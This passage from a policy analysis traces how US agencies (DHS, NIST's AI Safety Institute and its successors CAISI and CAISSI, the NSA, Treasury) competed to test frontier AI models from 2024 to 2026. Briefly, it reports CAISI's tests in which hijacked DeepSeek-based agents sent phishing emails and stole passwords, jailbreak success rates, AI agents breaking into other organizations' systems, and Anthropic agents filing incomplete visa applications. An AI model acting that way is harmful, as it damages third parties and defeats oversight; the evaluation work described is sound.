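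This is a strong objection to any conclusion about how much the department knew, but a weaker one to conclusions about what it claimed. Agencies can announce secret work without giving the results, as Nakasone did when he founded the NSA's center and as Helena Fu did when she told senators about the Energy Department's nuclear tests. A department that wanted responsibility for frontier risk would normally have to tell Congress and the other agencies, and some of what it told them would likely become public.

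The objection is also stronger for the NSA than for CDAO. Much of what the NSA does is secret, and it may well have studied hostile uses of frontier models before Biden asked it to. CDAO's work is far more open, and its officials consistently described it as adoption, from the task force to the contracts. Any secret studies of how China or Russia might use AI would also be part of the department's ordinary work of watching foreign militaries, and would not show that it wanted to protect the public from a model released by an American company.

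### Mission fit and its rivals

Mission fit explains most of this record. It predicts that a military department will see a new technology as a capability to acquire and as something an enemy may use. But the theory is flexible when applied to a department with so many missions. The department also defends against chemical and biological attack, so mission fit also predicts that it would claim the risk that a model might help someone make such a weapon. Instead, its main public task on the subject was to commission the biosecurity study that Biden's order required.

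Morton Halperin's idea of an organization's essence explains this case better, since the military's essence is combat. Senior commanders would be much less interested in protecting civilians from a misused chatbot than in faster targeting. But it is easy to decide afterwards what an organization's essence was, which weakens this explanation.

Under reputation theory, the department may also have stayed silent because CDAO needed the leading AI companies as suppliers and did not want to call their products dangerous. There is no direct evidence that its officials thought this way. The department's leaders were also willing to quarrel with Anthropic in public, though over the company's restrictions on military use.

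Presidential direction explains less about the Defense Department's AI offices than about NIST. Hicks and Nakasone acted before Biden's order, and the push for adoption continued under President Trump. Both presidents wanted the military to use more AI, so this continuity doesn't show what officials would have done if a president had told them to slow down. Presidential direction better explains Feinberg's decision to move CDAO, which he justified by citing the White House's plan.

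Budget-maximizing theory explains the Rapid Capabilities Cell poorly, but it explains the department's later plans better. Stanley told Congress that the department planned computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, partly to train the largest foundation models on classified data. He said the investments would be "significant, because they must be". If the department builds such models, it will become a developer of frontier AI as well as a customer. Stanley described the centres' power supply, location and military uses, but gave no plan for testing the models trained there for dangerous abilities.

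## The change of administration in 2025: the board ended, the institute renamed

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he inherited two AI bodies that Congress had not created, the AI board at DHS and the AI Safety Institute at NIST. By early March the board no longer existed. The institute lost its director and then its name, but kept most of its work and gained new tasks. Because both bodies faced the same president in the same months, comparing them helps separate what the White House wanted from what depended on the bodies themselves.

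### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He justified the cancellations by criticizing diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, without mentioning AI, so the revocation gave little sign of what he wanted agencies to do about frontier models.

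When Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the institute's creation, he did not immediately rescind Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Instead, he gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. He is not known to have withdrawn the AI memorandum in 2025, so the institute may still have been under instruction to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

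On 23 January, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would have to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to be an obstacle to the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

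The review could have covered both bodies, since Biden's order had called for the board and Commerce had announced the institute as a response to Biden's direction. Officials would have had to consider each one's effect on AI. But DHS had emptied the board three days earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How the board ended

On 20 January Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, effective immediately. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) quotes his memo, in which he said he wanted to eliminate "the misuse of resources" and have the department put national security first. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that he invited dismissed members to reapply, so he may have expected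 the committees to continue. A DHS spokesperson gave The Record a more political reason, that the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine the president's agenda.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia lost their seats on the same day as advisers on towing vessels, Great Lakes pilots and customs fees. Reporters and members of Congress paid most attention to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Huffman had not mentioned that board by name either, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. At a House hearing two days later, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, worried that the investigation would be delayed. Mark Green, the Republican chair, replied that the new leaders should be able to decide the review board's future.

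The main objection in the Senate came from Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. On 29 January he wrote to Kristi Noem, the newly confirmed secretary, and urged her to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. Peters accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers, but he called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted". He pointed out that Congress had required many of the committees, and he defended those on school safety, Great Lakes shipping and cyberattacks. The AI board appeared only in a list at the end of his letter. If any member of Congress made a public case for the AI board, it attracted little notice.

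On 19 February, in the White House's *Executive Order 14217* (2025), Trump ordered agencies to close six advisory committees, none of them at DHS, and gave three aides 30 days to propose others. Before that deadline, DHS ended the AI board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March, and published the decision on 13 March in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The department gave the same reason for all eight, that closing them was in its best interest. It also cited the Federal Advisory Committee Act, although Mayorkas had exempted the AI board from that law.

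Peters had attached to his letter a list of 35 DHS committees and their legal basis. Seven of the eight bodies in the March notice are on that list, and the table shows how they were distributed.

| Legal basis in Peters's list | Committees | Ended in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by Congress | 20 | 0 |
| The department's own authority | 10 | 5 |
| A president's order | 4 | 1 (the AI board) |
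| "Authorized by Law", under the Homeland Security Act's general power | 1 | 1 |

An act of Congress protected a committee from closure, but did not protect its members from dismissal. This fits Lewis's finding that a statute helps an agency survive, though here the reason is simply that a secretary cannot lawfully abolish a committee that Congress requires. Of the four committees that were based on a president's order, only the AI board had lost its order. This made the board unusually vulnerable, but the revocation cannot fully explain its closure, because DHS also closed committees that no recent president had ordered.

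The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let companies and officials discuss threats to infrastructure in private, was also closed. Four months later, the White House asked DHS to expand the sharing of this kind of information about AI, which suggests that officials did not weigh each body's usefulness before closing it.

### The institute's uncertain months

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February 2025. Reuters reported that the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris that month would not include any of the institute's staff. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

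Later in February, news organizations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, some of them at the institute. The institute was especially vulnerable because it was little more than a year old, and new federal employees usually have weaker protection against dismissal. In early March, NIST dismissed fewer people than the reported 500 or so, but it did not publish how many of them worked on AI.

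In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed its research agreement with members of the institute's consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped a request for tools to label synthetic content and trace its origin. Most of these changes concerned narrower harms than frontier risk, and they did not change the institute's separate testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

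Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A week later, NIST (2025) told its outside advisers that the center would remain part of the agency. NIST had an acting director, and six of the seven officials it presented under "leadership changes" were also acting.

### The old mandate and the new one

No statute established the institute, so its old mandate is spread across Commerce's 2023 announcement, its 2024 strategy and Biden's October memorandum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's tasks in one place. The table compares the old mandate with CAISI's tasks.

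| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Access to major models before and after release | Voluntary agreements; timing of access not specified | Kept in outline |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risk | Unclassified tests | Unclassified tests | Kept |
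| Models that act on their own or automate AI development | Tests | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Methods and guidance | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Other agencies | Chair of the TRAINS taskforce | Coordinate tests with Defense, Energy, DHS, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Foreign models | No specific task in its main documents | Assess capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
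| Foreign governments | Build a network of similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology; seek US dominance of international standards | Replaced |

The largest loss for frontier risk was the work on models that act on their own, because it came closest to testing for loss of control. Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" favours dangers with a record of earlier attacks, and there is no record of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

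Lutnick described the change as a release from "censorship and regulations" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Because the institute's guidance had been voluntary, the renaming gave companies little new legal freedom. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* focused more on the administration's preference for light regulation and on the new international task. It noted that Kelly's early plans had included watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real content, a subject missing from CAISI's list.

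FedScoop's judgement is accurate for contact with industry and for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risk. It is less accurate for the international work, where NIST's staff went from building a network of safety institutes to resisting other governments' rules. Under Lewis's rule on renamed agencies, the institute survived its renaming in June 2025, though Commerce's list omitted some of its tasks.

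### What the AI Action Plan gave to whom

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had requested, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the White House science office led the drafting and would oversee the work. The plan makes recommendations but lacks the deadlines that Biden had attached to most of his frontier tasks. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), divides the work on frontier models and AI incidents among several agencies.

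| Task | Lead | Named partners |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Developers, national security agencies and research institutions |
| Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | CAISI | None |
| Set up a center to share warnings about AI security threats | DHS | CAISI and the National Cyber Director |
| Add AI to the standards and methods of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity companies |
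| Encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | Defense, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence | White House offices |
| Research how models work, how people can control them and how to make them resist attack | DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency | CAISI and the National Science Foundation |

CAISI had a wider evaluation role than the institute. According to the House committee's summary, it would help evaluate threats including radiological and nuclear weapons, which Biden had left to the Energy Department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate models in partnership with their developers, as the institute had. The White House did not announce a transfer of the NNSA's secret tests, and the NNSA continued its work with Anthropic. CAISI may therefore have gained a coordinating role on nuclear questions without access to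 the information that makes such tests useful.

The research task brought loss of control back into federal plans, though not into CAISI's main duties. The House committee explains "AI control" as keeping AI systems under human control. The White House chose DARPA to lead the research, which it justified by the need to rely on AI in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. That purpose is narrower than finding out whether a commercial model is safe to release.

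DHS's new center would be an information sharing and analysis center, through which companies in one sector exchange warnings about attacks. It would serve critical infrastructure, the subject of the AI board that DHS had closed in March. The White House also recommended that CISA update its cyber incident response instructions so that security officers consult CAISI and their agencies' AI officers where appropriate. DHS thus kept the AI work closest to its daily operations even without a board.

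Several policy groups liked these parts of the plan. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted that it had earlier recommended both CAISI-led evaluations and the new center for sharing threat information. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's attention to weapons risk and argued that both parties should want the government to have the staff, expertise and legal authority to deal with it. The plan recommends recruiting AI researchers, but it gives CAISI no power over a company that declines to cooperate.

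The law firm Steptoe raised a different possibility in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. CAISI cannot issue regulations, but other agencies might use its evaluations to apply laws they already enforce. The White House had suggested in its AI Action Plan that regulators consider this over time, but it also called for a review of the FTC's Biden-era investigations and orders, to remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Any use of CAISI's results by regulators was therefore likely to be slow.

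### CAISI's first evaluations

In September 2025 NIST announced that CAISI and its British counterpart had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST attributed the task to Trump's plan, but also wrote that the center had been helping American developers in this field "for the last year". That year began in the autumn of 2024, under Biden, so by NIST's account the work had continued while the institute's future was in doubt.

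Five days later CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three models from the company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. The institute's main benchmarks in 2024 had all been public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

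- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 tests.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
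- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

The hijacking result matters to any company that lets a model act for it. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The jailbreak result is more relevant to frontier risk, but it is less informative than the gap suggests. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a determined attacker can retrain a model to remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. Frontier risk depends more on how capable the model is without safeguards, and CAISI found DeepSeek behind on cyber tasks.

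The cost comparison used a single American model, which CAISI chose as a match for DeepSeek's performance. Downloads are a loose measure of use, and their growth started from a low point because DeepSeek had released R1, its first widely known model, only that January. The test for party narratives addressed a political concern that the White House had named in its plan, and it has little to do with large-scale harm.

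Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2024 the institute had warned readers not to treat its comparisons as an endorsement of any model. This evaluation put NIST's reputation for neutrality at more risk, because the secretary in charge of the agency presented its measurements as a victory for American companies. Reputation theory can still explain why CAISI was willing to criticize a model so openly. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could have withdrawn theirs.

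CAISI's findings about American companies' rivals were mixed. In November it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The evaluations continued in 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of a test that April. In a preliminary study of Kimi K3, NIST cautioned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. Such caveats are closer to the institute's 2024 reports than to Lutnick's statement.

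### Why one ended and the other survived

If the new administration had closed the institute, it would have lost the institute's technical staff, its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its partnership with British testers. The board had only its outside members and had already published its main product, and closing it interrupted no known project.

But useful work did little to protect the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, when Huffman dismissed its members in the middle of their investigation of a serious Chinese attack. The reports of job cuts at NIST also suggest that some officials were prepared to lose the institute's specialists. The institute's expertise better explains why Lutnick would want to keep it in June, once he had considered it, than how it survived February.

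Industry support is a stronger explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent, and both supported it again when the White House invited comments on its action plan. Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the institute, while OpenAI suggested remaking it as a single route through which companies could deal with the federal government, in return for relief from state AI laws. Lutnick's phrase "primary point of contact" resembles OpenAI's proposal, although Biden's memorandum had already given the institute a similar role.

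The heads of both companies had also sat on the DHS board, but neither is known to have asked the administration to keep it. The difference makes sense because a federal test gave a company something to show customers and state legislators, while a chief executive didn't need a seat on an advisory board to reach the new White House. There is no public evidence that Lutnick acted because companies asked him to, so their influence is only inferred from what they wanted and what they got.

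National security explains what CAISI was assigned to do better than it explains why the institute survived. Commerce kept the subjects that were easiest to defend as security work and added foreign models as a subject, which suited a president who spoke of dominance. The board could have made a similar case, since it had "security" in its name and dealt with attacks on power grids and pipelines, but Huffman dismissed its members, citing national security.

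The institute also had an advantage in Congress because Republicans who disliked Biden's order already had a version of the institute that they could support. Republican Jay Obernolte's 2024 bill proposed a similar center, and in 2026 the House Science Committee described the bill as consistent with both Lutnick's announcement and the action plan.

The remaining explanation is chance, or more exactly the legal form that Biden's officials had chosen for each body. The board was an advisory committee at DHS, where acting secretary Huffman dismissed every adviser on his first day. If Biden had asked DHS to host a small testing office instead, Huffman's memo would not have affected it. Closing the institute required a decision about the institute itself, and its supporters had four and a half months to argue for it before Lutnick made one.

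This seems the best explanation for the board's end, while staff and industry support seem to explain more of the institute's survival. This explanation also makes the case a weaker test of presidential direction. The board disappeared after the president who wanted it left office, as that theory predicts, but there is no sign that Trump or his advisers compared the two bodies or judged advice on AI in infrastructure less valuable than tests of frontier models.

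The institute's survival still depended on the commerce secretary and the White House. Lutnick had renamed it CAISI by announcement, and it had no more legal protection than before, so the administration could restrict its work in 2026 without asking Congress.

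## The 2026 dispute over who tests frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave a limited group of companies and organizations access so they could look for weaknesses. Within weeks, Commerce Department officials and the president's national security aides were competing for control of government testing, a job few agencies had sought when the danger was mostly hypothetical.

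The NSA was already testing Mythos by May, according to several unnamed people cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that the NSA had to have "the most capable hacking tools". He was describing Mythos as something to use as well as test. An intelligence agency that tests a new model gets it before almost anyone else, which gave the intelligence side a motive NIST had never had for wanting the work.

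### The agreements that disappeared from the website

On 5 May CAISI, the NIST unit that had begun as the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release and do related research. Axios reported that CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was new to the job. His predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly been forced out after four days.

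A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement. According to Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* (CNN, August 2026), the White House had asked it to because the agreements would conflict with an AI order Trump planned to sign. A person familiar with the matter gave a similar account to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, who may be the same people. The agreements seem to have survived, since Gold's sources were still citing them in August as a reason to keep testing at Commerce.

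The White House was also considering a larger change. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *Washington Post*, May) reported that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One source called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". Defense One, relaying the *Post*'s report, said that Commerce officials opposed a White House proposal for an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. It did not name the official behind the proposal.

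### Who leads, who is consulted and who is missing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had rejected an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days to examine a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was shortened to 30 days.

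In section 3 of the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of two tasks, both due by 1 August:

1. Develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. Design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

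The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, such as banks or power companies. The public may get the model even later, although some news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of models.

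The table compares these roles with the ones that President Biden assigned in his October 2024 memorandum.

| Body | Testing role under Biden's memorandum | Role under section 3 of Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and its testing unit | Unit is the main contact with companies and runs most unclassified tests | NIST consulted; unit not named |
| NSA | Classified cyber tests | Joint lead; its director decides which models are covered |
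| DHS | Helps to plan classified chemical and biological tests | Joint lead, through CISA |
| Treasury | None | Joint lead |
| Energy | Nuclear and radiological tests | Not named |

Trump's order did not name the Director of National Intelligence or the FTC either, so it did not include the proposed intelligence centre. But it gave the most important decision to the NSA, which is also an intelligence agency.

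Axios reported that the order gave CAISI no role, while the Congressional Research Service lists NIST among the bodies involved in the voluntary framework. Both are accurate. Trump told the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" on both tasks. NIST's director could send CAISI's experts, but nobody has to ask for them. If Gold's sources are right that the White House also kept CAISI out of interagency meetings, the consultation may have meant little. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about CAISI's absence.

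Trump's definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a pathogen or deceived its operators. The order therefore left much of CAISI's 2025 mandate, which included unclassified tests for biological and chemical dangers, without a replacement. It did not end the Energy Department's nuclear work. Three days later Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that brought the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence back in a different role. They were to join the Defense Department and the NSA in helping companies secure data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing.

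Trump made the new tasks subject to existing appropriations, so they came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for another of its tasks, a clearinghouse for information on software flaws.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s account. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that Trump had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

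The *Journal*'s sources were unnamed, but in a statement to the newspaper, a White House spokeswoman did not deny its account and said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described publication as halted.

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the model, released that week with extra safeguards. The Brennan Center reported that officials had apparently acted on another company's tip about a way around those safeguards. The Brennan Center's date for the ban is probably right because it wrote within days of the ban, although Gold places the ban before the June order. The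 administration later settled the matter and Anthropic released the models widely. Ten days before the ban, Trump had given Commerce only a consulting role in classified testing, but the department then used a compulsory power that none of the three lead agencies had used.

### The case for the NSA and the case for CAISI

The argument for the NSA is that it has secret knowledge of cyberattacks, which is probably why it got the classified tests in 2024. A tester who relies on that knowledge may not be able to explain a judgement to anyone without a clearance, and a public report might tell attackers which models to use and for what. These arguments are strongest for cyber capabilities, the only kind the order covers.

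CAISI already had a staff of about 30, according to Gold, and formal access to models from five companies. Some of her sources called it the only agency properly staffed for the work, and thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. An engineer at an AI company may need to know how a test worked to fix the flaw it found. But Biden's 2024 division of cyber testing had offered a way around this problem, and Gold reports that the NSA was already working with CAISI. CAISI and the NSA were alternatives mainly because officials disagreed about who should be in charge.

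Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that CAISI should be used more because only the government could adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. This is a good argument for government testing, but it supports using the NSA or the Energy Department at least as much, since they hold the classified information.

The case for publishing CAISI's results is stronger than the case for keeping them secret. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published findings helped American researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. DeepSeek's weights are public, so foreign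 governments and criminals can test its models themselves, and secrecy mostly keeps CAISI's results from people who might buy or use the models. Secrecy is more useful for an unreleased American model, because CAISI's findings could expose a weakness before the developer fixes it.

Secret testing also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned, assess the evaluations. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside assessment would take up scarce time in a 30-day review, though the centres already have secure facilities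 and staff.

CISA and the Treasury had weaker claims. The Brennan Center noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Treasury understands security threats to banks, but the Brennan Center argued that it lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risk. The *Journal* reported that the order was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so his standing with the president may explain the choice better than his department's qualifications.

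### CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its main AI page. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

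On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center's allocation was $10 million a year, the same as the limit Congress had set in 2024 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also acting as the center's director. The June order requires the three lead agencies to consult the head of NIST but leaves out the center.

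White House officials were also taking more control of the unit. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the unit about six months earlier. Both officials were unnamed and had reason to make their own side look good.

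In November, AP reported a looser arrangement. Two unnamed former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

On 4 October, Trump created a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four leaders is a Commerce official, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

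*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan counts the force's 120 days to finish its work from that meeting, which gives a deadline of 12 February 2027. Members also agreed to commission a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last comes close to loss of control, which was missing from the June order.

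The White House had not yet published the charter, so early accounts rely on a copy obtained by the *Journal* and Politico. According to these accounts, the force must report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. It may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael is to build the reporting system. Trump gave him this role, which is new for a senior official in his department because the department had previously shown little interest in civilian models.

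The task force immediately took up an incident in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that his team told Anthropic right away to help the affected organizations fix their systems. But the task force's members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it was no substitute for legislation.

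On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The confirmation came four days before Trump made Ferguson a vice chair of the force, so the inquiry looks like the agency's own claim, unless the White House had asked for it privately. The FTC acted only after a summer in which these companies' agents had broken into other organizations' systems. A product that damages someone else's computers is much closer to the FTC's usual work than a chatbot that might help with a pathogen.

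### Which explanations survive 2026

The documents and appointments of 2026 reliably show who got the job of testing frontier models. Most of the evidence about who wanted it, and why, comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had taken sides.

Autonomy theory explains this dispute better than it explained the AI Safety Institute in 2024. By May 2026 Commerce had agreements that no other department had, and its officials opposed a plan to move the work elsewhere, as James Q. Wilson would have advised. But Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to help run his unit, which is evidence against the theory because an executive who prized undisputed control would not do that.

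The dispute also strengthens the case for mission fit. The models that the institute tested in late 2024 were still far from matching an expert hacker. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release, and the NSA was testing it within weeks. The NSA's mission had not changed, but the models had become relevant to it. Mission fit also explains why biological dangers dropped out of a testing scheme led by two cybersecurity agencies and the Treasury, but not why the Treasury was one of the leaders.

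Niskanen's theory that officials try to maximize their budgets fits the dispute worst, because agencies competed for work that brought them no money. Its defenders could reply that officials secure a task first and ask for funds later. The fiscal 2028 budget requests, particularly the Treasury's, will be a fairer test.

Reputation theory explains the form of the new testing better than it explains the competition for it. The NSA's director classifies models by capability and in secret, so he never has to tell the public that a model is safe. But the theory predicts that NIST's leaders would defend publication, because the agency's scientific standing depends on it. None of them is known to have objected openly, though they may have complained in private or judged that a public quarrel with the White House would do them more harm than staying quiet. Bureau-shaping theory will be tested if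 Clayton, who told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", seeks enforcement powers. So far he has taken on coordination and advice, the kind of work the theory predicts senior officials will prefer.

Presidential direction explains the outcome. White House officials had an announcement removed, stopped CAISI's reports and began to supervise its staff, all without asking Congress. David Lewis's findings on agencies created without a statute suggest that having one would have made some of this harder. But explaining the dispute by presidential direction assumes that the White House knows what it wants. Trump rejected one draft of the order and signed another, and in June he left out the Director of National Intelligence, whom he put in charge of AI policy four months later. His choices decided who won each round, but the competition began among his subordinates.

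Industry support also looks like a weaker explanation for the institute's survival in 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI again called for CAISI to be strengthened, and Gold reported in August that much of the industry still regarded the center as its natural contact in government. This support may have helped to keep CAISI open, but it did not protect CAISI's role.
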